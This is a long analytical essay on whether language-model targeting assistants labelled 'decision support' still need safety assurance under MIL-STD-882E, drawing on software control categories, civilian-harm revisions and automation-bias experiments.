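# Does calling military language models "decision support" exempt them from safety assurance?

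## What the decision-support label claims and what safety assurance asks

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, for example to help air-defense crews detect objects in the sky. Companies now build them around language models, and officials and vendors usually describe these systems as advisory. People disagree about whether software that only advises needs the kind of safety evidence that engineers expect for a missile or a flight-control computer.

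In a simple case, an intelligence cell feeds a day of intercepted calls and written reports on satellite images into a language model. The model outputs a ranked list of ten possible targets, with a few lines of reasons for each. An officer reads the list and approves one target, and some hours later an artillery battery fires on it.

The software here is a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and customers adapt to many tasks. A language model is a foundation model that works mainly with text. The cell does ISTAR work (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which means finding and identifying targets. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) call ISTAR the military use of AI most grounded in actual deployments in *Mind the Gap*. A US project close to the example already exists. Tucker (2026) reported on it in June in *Agentic-AI tool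 aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

The list is part of the targeting cycle, which runs from gathering data to choosing a target, striking it and assessing the result. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the version US air planners use. Commanders issue guidance, staff develop and nominate targets, planners match weapons and aircraft to them, and a formal order goes out to the squadrons. Crews then fly the missions, and analysts assess the damage. The model in the example is used early, at nomination, and everyone at later stages starts from the list.

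Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also define decision support more broadly than everyday usage suggests. They describe a system that takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, shares information, connects to other military systems, and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. Their example of this automation is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform now in use across US commands. Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit once a person approves the target, and that approval is the only step between the recommendation and the order.

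### Safety assurance

Safety assurance uses analysis, testing and documented argument to justify confidence that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. It begins with hazards. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage. (AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition, dates the current text to September 2023.) In the example, one hazard is that the model attaches a militia commander's name to the wrong house.

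Engineers then assess each hazard's risk, which combines how severe the outcome could be with how likely it is. Any hazard that could kill someone goes into the top severity category, "catastrophic". Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A separate level covers hazards that designers have removed.

Many industries then use a safety case to show that the risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

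Safety assurance requires evidence for a specific use, which is awkward for a general-purpose model because its error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old and the rates have probably changed, but a spread that wide is a reason to test a model on the task it will perform. Good results on summarizing English-language reports would be weak evidence that a model can rank targets from intercepted calls in a regional dialect.

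Khlaaf and West reproduce a scale with four bands for how often a safety function may fail when called on. The loosest allows failure between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and the strictest allows at most one failure in 10,000. If the targeting assistant put a civilian house at the top of one list in twenty, its failure rate would be 5 percent, which is in the loosest band. Choosing the band a targeting assistant ought to meet requires a judgment about how much risk to tolerate. Khlaaf and West want elected and regulatory bodies to make that judgment and developers only to supply the measurements.

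AI companies usually mean something different by "AI safety". The term often refers to alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, or to whether it refuses dangerous requests. Those properties matter, but a well-aligned model that declines every request for help with nerve agents can still misread a grid reference. A developer's report on refusals and alignment therefore cannot replace evidence about wrong target nominations, though a reader could easily mistake a report labelled "safety testing" for such evidence.

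### Three claims inside one label

Officials justify these tools mostly by saying that they help people make better decisions faster. The Department of Defense wrote in 2023 that recent AI technologies "enable leaders to make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield". *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) quotes this line along with similar statements from other governments. It also quotes a NATO document describing Anticipe, a planning tool from the French company Thales, as giving commanders "actionable insights when they need it most".

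An argument that the "decision support" label justifies less checking can rest on any of three claims, each of which depends on different facts: a person decides, so errors get caught; the software is not a weapon, so weapons rules do not apply; or the use is low-risk, so light checks are enough.

In the US process, several people can stop a bad target nomination, and using a language model to draft the first list removes none of their reviews. Admiral Brad Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws largely on interviews, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Staff found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered them down to the lawful ones and set priorities. The software then routed each strike request up the chain of command.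 Air planners also work to limits on collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property.

The older process is also flawed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They add that air planners have kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that different headquarters have ended up with different versions. Such ordinary clerical errors can kill civilians or friendly troops. A single up-to-date database would prevent some of them, and staff could spend the hours saved on checking.

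The value of human review depends on what information the reviewers can check the model's output against. A lawyer who works from the model's summary of a file sees only what the model included. If the summary garbles an intercepted communication, the lawyer, the collateral-damage analyst and the commander can all approve the same mistake, so three reviews offer little more protection than one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking, would make them less likely to catch it. Supporters of the decision-support claim seldom mention that if human review is what stops a wrong target nomination from becoming a strike, then it is a safety function, and somebody has to measure how often it fails.

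The software in the example is not a weapon in the narrow sense that it carries no warhead and steers nothing. Even Khlaaf and West, among the sharpest critics of military language models, write that AI "is not itself a weapon". Probasco and colleagues also separate decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its final approach or directing a drone swarm. International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force without human intervention after someone activates them. A tool that gives an officer a list falls outside that definition. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, think this concentration has overshadowed uses of AI that may matter more.

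Weapons rules and safety engineering requirements are separate, so a system exempt from one is not automatically exempt from the other. MIL-STD-882E, where a contract invokes it, covers hazards in defense systems, equipment and infrastructure, including software. It can therefore apply to things that are not weapons, such as a fuel depot.

The low-risk claim is right about many uses of decision-support systems. Probasco and colleagues list tasks that include summarizing news coverage, mapping supply chains and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. A poor news summary wastes an analyst's time, so summarizing news shouldn't require the same evidence as choosing artillery targets, which is on the same list.

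The claim is most persuasive on the drawbacks of heavy checks. Deliberate air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that the steps software could speed up take 60 of those hours. They recall that General Tommy Franks, who led the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Troops can die during such a wait, and requiring years of certification before anyone may use a better tool would also do harm.

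The figure that supporters cite most comes from XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. The corps achieved this striking result in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The comparison concerns efficiency and does not include the rate of misidentified targets for either cell. The version of Maven that Probasco described used computer vision to pick out objects in images and digital workflow to replace manual steps, so the gain is weak evidence about language models.

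Army leaders hoped to go further, to 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, having fewer staff starts to reduce the human review that the label depends on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves list pressure to cut people and time from decisions among the risks of these systems, along with a decline in cross-checking.

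Supporters can reply that these tools improve through use. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, and when soldiers noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm, they got the developers to improve it. But this kind of checking only works for faults that users can see, and they may not see that a target is wrong when it comes with fluent reasons.

### The critics' rule

Critics answer all three claims by classifying the software according to what happens when its output is wrong. If a bad ranking can get a family killed, the ranking function is safety-critical, even if an officer signs off on the result and the software is called "support." Khlaaf and West apply this test, arguing that decision-support systems must meet established risk thresholds like any other defense system. Khlaaf and colleagues had earlier complained that policymakers worried about chatbots helping to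 build chemical or nuclear weapons while ISTAR, where errors already put civilians' lives at stake, went largely unexamined. Nadibaidze and colleagues object that words such as "support" and "assist" assume that the software helps the person, when in some cases it appears to diminish the person's role. Witnesses testified in Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

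The rule is too broad on its own, because maps and weather forecasts also inform lethal decisions and can kill when they are wrong. A workable version must also consider how far the software's output determines what people then do. A list of ten targets determines which ten places the officer thinks about, while a forecast is one input among many.

### No assurance, or less of it

Much of the dispute comes from conflating the claim that advisory software is exempt from safety assurance with the claim that it needs less assurance than a weapon does. Critics tend to attack exemption, while the more careful supporters defend only the lighter requirement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the US military to adopt these systems quickly, yet they assume that operators will need training and certification and that testing will continue after deployment.

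CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has recommended that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination, units would recertify regularly, and a designated officer would record errors and harms, much as the services already record mishaps. These are serious measures, but most of them govern the people around the software. The Department of Defense ranks procedures and training last in its order of preference for reducing risk, and advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could kill.

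US policy in 2026 has moved toward less assurance without abolishing it. Kane and Chaudhry describe a January strategy that required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release and created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive testing requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. In October, Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covered a congressional watchdog's report in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

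Advisory software may not be formally exempt from safety assurance, but that may not help much in practice. Lighter assurance still needs a justification, such as evidence that human review catches the errors that matter, and someone with the authority to refuse. If the board waives the tests and no office has to replace them, a program could comply with every remaining rule and field the targeting assistant without knowing how often it ranks the wrong house first.

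## A targeting assistant under the US military's own safety standard

The risk thresholds that Khlaaf and West want foundation models to meet originated with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian reactors. Starr wanted engineers to estimate how many people a technology would kill and how often, and elected representatives and regulators to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. Designers would aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

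Risk analysts separate individual risk, one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations rely too heavily on the societal measure. A targeting tool that puts one wrong house on a strike list every week would count for little on a societal-risk scale built for reactor accidents, even though the families in those houses would face a very high individual risk.

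The failure scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce has four bands, called safety integrity levels. Level 1 is the loosest and allows failures up to 10 percent of the time. Each higher level allows a tenth as many, so level 2 allows 0.1 to 1 percent. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the failure rate, so a level 2 function cuts the number of dangerous events by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

These levels suit the human check at least as well as they suit the model. Suppose the assistant nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers at level 1 could approve up to five of the 50. At level 2, they would approve at most one wrong target for every 2,000 nominations.

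Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 test cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. The test files must also resemble the ones a unit will use, which is hard to arrange before a war. *Safety and War*, from the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, treats as an open question whether AI systems can reach safety-critical levels of assurance for a stated use.

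Khlaaf and West say developers should not use average human performance as the threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so it can pose different dangers even at the same error rate. The warning is reasonable because officers who know how a tired analyst goes wrong may not know how a language model does. But it goes too far if it rules out comparing the two. Commanders choosing between an old process and a new one need to measure both to know which kills fewer people by mistake.

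Khlaaf and West twice describe AI as a support or automation function, as part of an argument about arms races. They argue that a state can demonstrate a nuclear warhead's power by setting one off but can't do the same with AI, so boasts about military AI are hard to check. The description doesn't undercut their main claim or concede the vendors' point, because Starr's limits were for power stations, which aren't weapons either. Khlaaf has since objected to using language models in both decision support and autonomous weapons because they fabricate outputs, and has criticized narrow views of human oversight.

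How much assurance a support function needs depends on what could stop its output from causing harm, but Khlaaf and West don't work that out for a particular product. They cite MIL-STD-882 as a source of thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no fixed limit on deaths. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The standard is more specific about how much analysis and testing a program must do for each kind of software, including software that only informs people.

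### One model, four classifications

The hazard in the earlier example, a militia commander's name attached to the wrong house, has a severity of "catastrophic", a category that also covers permanent total disability and losses of $10 million or more. The next category down, "critical", includes permanent partial disability and injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. Under the standard, anything whose mishap would fall into either category is "safety-critical". "Safety-related" refers to the two lower categories, "marginal" and "negligible", which cover injuries that cause someone to miss a few days' work or less.

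The assistant plainly meets the standard's definition of a safety-critical item, which covers any hardware or software that could contribute to a hazard with catastrophic or critical potential. A vendor might instead cite the narrower definition of a safety-critical function, which requires that a failure directly result in a mishap. The ranking function arguably falls outside that definition because an officer must approve the list before artillery is fired. The standard also counts commercial off-the-shelf products as software, so a model bought ready-made can still be a safety-critical item.

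For software, the Department of Defense drops the usual estimate of likelihood because it considers the failure probability of a single software function too hard to determine. Engineers instead combine severity with a software control category, which describes how much the software controls or informs a hazardous function. This gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, and each value requires a minimum amount of analysis and testing, called the level of rigor. The table shows the results for software whose failure could kill someone.

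| Software control category | What the software does | Criticality index | Work the program owes | Risk it records if it skips the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, no safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and supplies no safety-significant information | 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the classification | None |
| 4, influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing | Medium |
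| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, or issues commands that a person must complete, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | The work for index 3, plus analysis of the design | Serious |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | The work for index 2, plus analysis of the code | High |
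| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | The same as for category 2 | High |

The same model, with the same weights and error rate, can therefore require no safety work or every kind of analysis in the table, depending on how the program office describes its role.

An office could avoid safety work completely only if its software fell into category 5. The targeting assistant doesn't qualify, because category 5 excludes software that provides safety-significant information. So if the office applies the standard, calling the assistant advisory doesn't exempt it from safety work.

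Index 3 requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing. For the assistant, the requirements analysis might produce a rule that the model must never link a name to a building based on only one report. The architecture analysis would trace a mistranslated phone call through the system to check whether every reviewer reads the same mistranslation. Testers could plant similar names and outdated addresses in the files, then count how many wrong houses end up on the list.

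Index 2 adds the design, which for this product would include the model's standing instructions and the rules for choosing which documents it sees. Index 1 adds the code. Engineers can read conventional code line by line, but most of a language model's behavior comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read that way. A program that took the requirement literally might be unable to finish the work for any language model. If so, it would have to record a High risk or give the model a less dangerous job.

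### Between categories 3 and 4

The name "influential" suggests that decision support belongs in category 4. Supporters of that classification can also point to its wording, which covers information that an operator uses to make decisions but that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". They can argue that if the officer ignores the assistant's list, no one fires, so no one is killed.

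But category 4 covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. Information about whom to bomb is safety-critical, so on a strict reading it can't belong in category 4, even though the matrix has a cell that combines category 4 with catastrophic severity. Smith, a safety engineer at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, takes the strict view in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (2018), reading category 4 as implying both that a software failure causes no mishap and that the severity is marginal or negligible.

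Category 3 covers safety-critical information used for critical decisions, which seems to describe the assistant's output. But it also assumes that the system includes several redundant, independent mechanisms that tolerate faults, and Smith takes "several" to mean at least three. A program in which one officer checks the list doesn't have that many. Category 2 also fits badly, because its clause on displayed information concerns cases where an operator must immediately carry out a predetermined action, as when an alarm sounds. An advisory tool whose errors can be deadly and whose output has only one reviewer therefore has no obvious place on the scale.

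Smith's method is a rough way to choose. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and assumes that the software always fails. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), the armed services' guide to applying the standard, recommends the same assumption. The resulting probability of an accident shows how much protection everything else provides. Smith assigns an operator error a nominal probability of one in 1,000 and a hardware failure one in 10,000.

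With one officer as the only safeguard, the assistant's result is one in 1,000. Smith's rule of thumb puts results from one in 1,000 down to one in 100 million in category 2, so the assistant would get index 1. If we add a lawyer and a collateral-damage analyst who work independently and have the same error rate as the officer, the three probabilities multiply to one in a billion, which falls in category 3 and gives index 2.

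The multiplication is invalid, however, if all three reviewers depend on the same faulty summary, and the result could move back towards one in 1,000. The nominal error rate may also be too low. Reviewers who missed one wrong target in ten would put the assistant in the range where Smith thinks engineers must decide between category 2 and category 1. These figures are rough, and Smith devised them for systems such as missile launchers, but they show that the classification depends on evidence about human review. A program has to collect that evidence before it can honestly claim category 3.

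A program has a financial reason to prefer a less demanding software category, which Smith points out can save the cost of complex tasks such as code analysis. Smith recommends reaching that category by adding hardware controls, operator verification or other design features that reduce the software's autonomy. Describing an unchanged product as decision support would bring the same savings without adding any protection.

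### Fielding without the tests

A program can field the assistant without doing the required work, but the program office must record the missing work as a risk, at the level in the table's last column. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment, and documents the decision. Before the system exposes people to a known hazard, an authority designated under department instructions must accept the risk. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also formally agree.

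An office therefore benefits in two ways from picking category 4 over category 2. It has to do less analysis, and if it skips even that, it records a Medium risk instead of a High one. The users' representative has no formal say over a Medium risk. Under either category, nobody in the procedure represents the people who live near the target.

This arrangement differs greatly from Starr's division of labor, because the department both runs the program and decides what risk is acceptable. But it does at least leave a record, so after a bad strike an investigator could find out who knew that the tests were missing and who decided to go ahead. Program offices must also keep identifying hazards after fielding the software, including when it gets a new mission.

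Suppose the assistant puts a wrong house at the top of one list in 20 and the reviewing officer misses one such error in 1,000. About one list in 20,000 would then lead to a wrong strike. That rate falls in the "remote" band of the example probabilities in an appendix to the standard, and a remote chance of a catastrophic outcome is a Serious risk. If the officer missed one error in ten, the rate would be one list in 200, which is "occasional", and the risk would be High. Even a rate below one list in a million would leave a Medium risk.

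The Department of Defense prefers to remove a hazard through design. For the assistant, that could mean taking away the model's ability to link names to buildings and leaving that to an analyst who has the original reports. If removal isn't feasible, designers should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding engineered features, then warning devices, and finally procedures and training. An engineered feature might block any nomination that lacks two separate sources, and a warning might flag an address that is six months old.

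An officer's approval of a list is mainly a procedure backed by training, so the department's advice against relying on procedures and training alone applies to it. A program with no protection besides that approval is using the weakest permitted kind of mitigation for the most severe kind of harm. The advice is worded as "should", so a program can depart from it, but it still conflicts with the common argument that human approval is enough.

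The standard does count human action as a safeguard. A non-binding appendix grades software defects by how many independent interlocks or human actions still stand in the way of a catastrophic hazard. The risk is High if none remains, Serious if one does, Medium if two do, and Low if three do. A program with three truly independent reviewers could use this scale to defend a lighter classification.

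### Whether a mistaken strike is a mishap

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the standard covers only accidents, because a mishap must be unintentional. When an artillery battery destroys the house it aimed at, the gun has worked, the crew has followed orders and the commander meant to kill whoever was inside. On this view, choosing the wrong target is a matter for intelligence work and the laws of war, not safety engineering.

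The plain meaning of the definition supports a broader reading that counts this case as a mishap. The commander intended to kill a militia leader but unintentionally killed a family, and a faulty software output helped to cause their deaths. On its system safety web page, the Department of Defense describes mishaps as involving both military personnel and the public, which also supports the broader reading.

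A 2023 revision strengthened this reading but did not settle the matter. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, which the department issued on September 27. The change added a definition of civilian harm that covers the death or injury of civilians from military operations during hostilities. In the foreword, the department now also commits to reducing the risk of such harm. Programs must identify the safety requirements that apply to their system, and Change 1 added civilian-harm requirements to the examples of these.

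But Hales's list of changes doesn't include the definition of a mishap. The change also began with a narrower purpose than its wording suggests. The department's action plan on civilian harm called for it so that safety reviews of future weapons would consider features of munitions, such as the ability to abort a strike after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. The plan dealt with target misidentification, the failure most relevant to the assistant, under a separate objective.

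In practice, the objection has some merit. A program office could treat limiting civilian harm as a requirement for the bomb and leave the list of targets to the intelligence staff. The standard directs programs to use mishap data to identify hazards and to revise their risk estimates after fielding. If the military recorded mistaken strikes only in a separate system for civilian casualties, the engineers responsible for the assistant might never see the errors they most need to know about.

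System theoretic process analysis, a different way of analyzing hazards, avoids some of the argument over what counts as a failure. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes its use by the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The method starts with the losses each group wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length of time.

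Approving a strike on the wrong house is an unsafe action under this method even if every component worked as designed. This could happen if the model accurately summarized a report that was three months out of date. Mutuel's list of affected groups for a scout aircraft, which the Army canceled in 2024, included noncombatants alongside commanders and crews, so military safety engineers can include civilians in a hazard analysis without redefining a mishap.

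Congress or the department could also collect the data through AI incident reports. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describes draft legislation for such reporting in the department. Reportable incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably cause it. A wrong target nomination that an officer caught in time would probably qualify, and reports of these near misses would show how often human review is the only thing preventing a bad strike.

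### What the contract has to specify

MIL-STD-882E binds a company only if a contract invokes it. If the contract doesn't name particular tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. These include the control categories, the matrix and the rules on accepting risk, but not the separate task descriptions, such as the functional hazard analysis that would examine the assistant piece by piece.

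In their guide, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that if the statement of work omits the necessary safety tasks, the program will probably fail to meet service requirements. Officials also have to put those tasks into the request for proposals so that companies can include the work in their bids. If officials discover the need for in-depth safety testing after signing the contract, the program may have to pay extra for it.

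Department policy has at times required the standard more broadly than individual contracts do. Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, cites a 2004 memo that required programs to use the previous version of the standard in all developmental and sustaining engineering. In 2008 the department added a similar requirement to its main acquisition instruction. Those rules covered programs that develop or maintain systems. An office that buys accounts on a commercial chatbot may not think it is developing anything, even though its staff can give the chatbot intelligence reports and ask it for targets on the first day.

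Khlaaf and West describe a related gap in how the department evaluated foundation models. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to produce a framework for using them, but it concentrated on general capabilities and didn't start from established safety practice. The department then created a cell for rapid experimentation with the technology. An office that took the same approach could collect plenty of evidence that a model is useful without ever assigning it a control category.

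Other military rules can apply to matters the contract doesn't cover. The Army requires a safety certification before it releases equipment to soldiers. Mutuel expects AI that helps people make decisions to need this certification, even though it is near the bottom of Mutuel's scale, which runs from assistance to people up to advanced automation. But the certification process assesses whether equipment is safe for the soldiers who use it, so a tool could pass while endangering the people on its list.

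The contract objection is therefore legally correct, but it is a weak defense of the product. A missing clause can release a company from the duty to test its assistant, but it doesn't affect whether the assistant needs testing. The department writes the contracts, so it could add the clause.

### Maps, email and everything else

If information that feeds a lethal decision is safety-critical, the category could cover most of what a headquarters uses, including maps, spreadsheets and email. Treating all of these like missile software would be very expensive and might leave troops with worse tools. Critics' broad statements invite this objection. For example, Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, an essay on decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, treats all military weapon systems as safety-critical and includes failures in operations and processes as well as in equipment.

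The standard handles much of this by classifying each function separately. The services' guide recommends that analysts break a system into its functions and ask what happens if each one is unavailable, works incorrectly, runs out of sequence or runs at the wrong time. They identify each function's worst credible consequence, without counting any protection, and then assign its control category. Functions that aren't linked to a hazard need no safety work.

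A digital map might have one function that colors the terrain and another that converts coordinates between grid systems. An ugly color wastes a little time, but a conversion error can move a strike by hundreds of meters, so it makes sense to test the converter thoroughly and skip testing the colors. Similarly, the assistant's functions for checking spelling and arranging windows could get index 5, while its functions for matching names to houses and ranking targets get index 1 or 2.

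Email is a harder case. Category 5 excludes software that transports safety-significant data, so the objection is correct that, read literally, the category can't include an email system that carries strike coordinates. But in-depth safety testing of an ordinary email service would be a poor use of money. A commander could more cheaply forbid staff to email coordinates and give them a dedicated channel that checks each message for errors. The safety work would then apply to that channel, because it would perform the dangerous function.

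Email and the assistant also fail in different ways. Email can lose, delay or corrupt what somebody wrote, and engineers can list those failures and test for them. The assistant writes the nominations itself, so it can produce a false one in good grammar with plausible reasons, and no message check will detect it. A headquarters can reasonably demand more evidence about the assistant than about the map or the email system, even though all three contribute to the same strike.

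A language model's functions are harder to sort than a map's. Conventional software has separate pieces of code for separate jobs, and the guide recommends tracing each safety function to the code that performs it. A language model may use the same weights to correct spelling and to rank targets. The program can still separate these jobs by controlling what users may ask, what documents the model receives and where its answers go. If users can ask for anything, the cautious course is to classify the whole product by the most dangerous use it permits.

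### The next version

The 2012 text wasn't written with language models in mind. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defense industry association, pointed out that it contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. Mutuel thinks that current Army safety requirements are probably unsuited to AI, and lists problems that the older tasks barely address, such as whether the data cover dangerous situations and whether testing is independent of training. Mutuel's office has started to rewrite its own software regulation, including the criteria for severity, control and level of rigor.

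The department has been slow to replace the standard. In 2021 it set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Hales reports that the group identified 31 possible outside standards and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one in December 2022, partly because it didn't require a risk matrix or approval before exposing people to hazards.

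*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. If the group recommended keeping the standard and the department's standardization council agreed, there would be a revision F, followed by a revision G. Mutuel's plans for revision F include both civilian harm and AI. If the drafters carry out these plans, revision F could settle whether a mistaken strike is a mishap and where safety-critical advice belongs on the control scale.

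Revision F had not replaced MIL-STD-882E by mid-2026. In June, the standards index GlobalSpec still listed Change 1 of MIL-STD-882E as the current version (*Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023). The Department of the Air Force (2026) also cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated May 1.

Programs can fix the category problem without waiting for the new text. Under the current text, they can use their own version of the control table if the department formally approves it, though according to the guidance appendix, a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as the original. A program could add a category for software that supplies safety-critical information without several independent safeguards, and assign it index 1 whenever a mistake could kill someone. The targeting assistant would then clearly fit a category, and its developers could get it a lighter classification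 by building the missing safeguards and showing that they work.

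## Experiments and accidents that test the human check

Suppose a targeting assistant makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80 of the 100, 20 wrong recommendations get through. A commander who would accept at most one in 1,000 would need reviewers who catch at least 99 of the 100. These figures are illustrative, but anyone who relies on human review needs to know how often the model is actually wrong and how often reviewers notice.

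Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If the same staff rejected 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, they would lose 45 valid targets while stopping 80 bad ones. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but approve no valid targets, so a program has to measure both how often reviewers accept bad recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

Improving the model can matter more than improving the review. If developers cut the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations would be wrong. Even with no review, fewer bad recommendations would get through than in the first example. Supporters of these tools can fairly argue this only if someone has measured the error rate on the task itself. Public benchmarks don't measure that rate, because they don't include a unit's classified intercepts.

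The simple calculation also assumes that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose the model misread a report in 60 of the 100 wrong cases, and in the other 40 the report was out of date. A reviewer who opens the reports might catch 57 of the misreadings and none of the other 40, so 43 errors get through. A second reviewer with the same reports would still leave at least 40 errors, whereas only about 18 would remain if that reviewer independently missed the same share. Catching the errors caused by outdated reports requires a new source, such as recent drone video of the house.

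### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

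People with a middling background in AI relied on the algorithm most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after its advice peaked at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. But the researchers compared different people and didn't train anyone, so the study can't show what a course would do.

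Some changed answers were improvements, because the algorithm's advice was sometimes right. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

Most participants weren't good at the task on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, each with two possible answers and no time limit, where guessing would have given 2.5. A reviewer with that little skill adds almost nothing as a check, however skeptical they are of the machine.

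### Cadets at West Point

Soldiers might do better than the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate the risk from bad advice. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and AI background, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

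This is good evidence for human review. If reviewers followed only 8 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the opening example, they would catch 92 percent of the errors, well above the assumed 80 percent but still short of 99.

Several features of the experiment, however, probably make the human check look more effective than it is. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, while an officer who receives a ranked list starts from the model's answer. Kahn and colleagues also left the harder rounds out of this measure because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice by eye. Reviewers who have only a model's summary are in the same position. And a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm had no reason to switch, so the wrong answer stood without counting as automation bias. This may have happened fairly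 often, since cadets got 23 percent of their practice rounds wrong.

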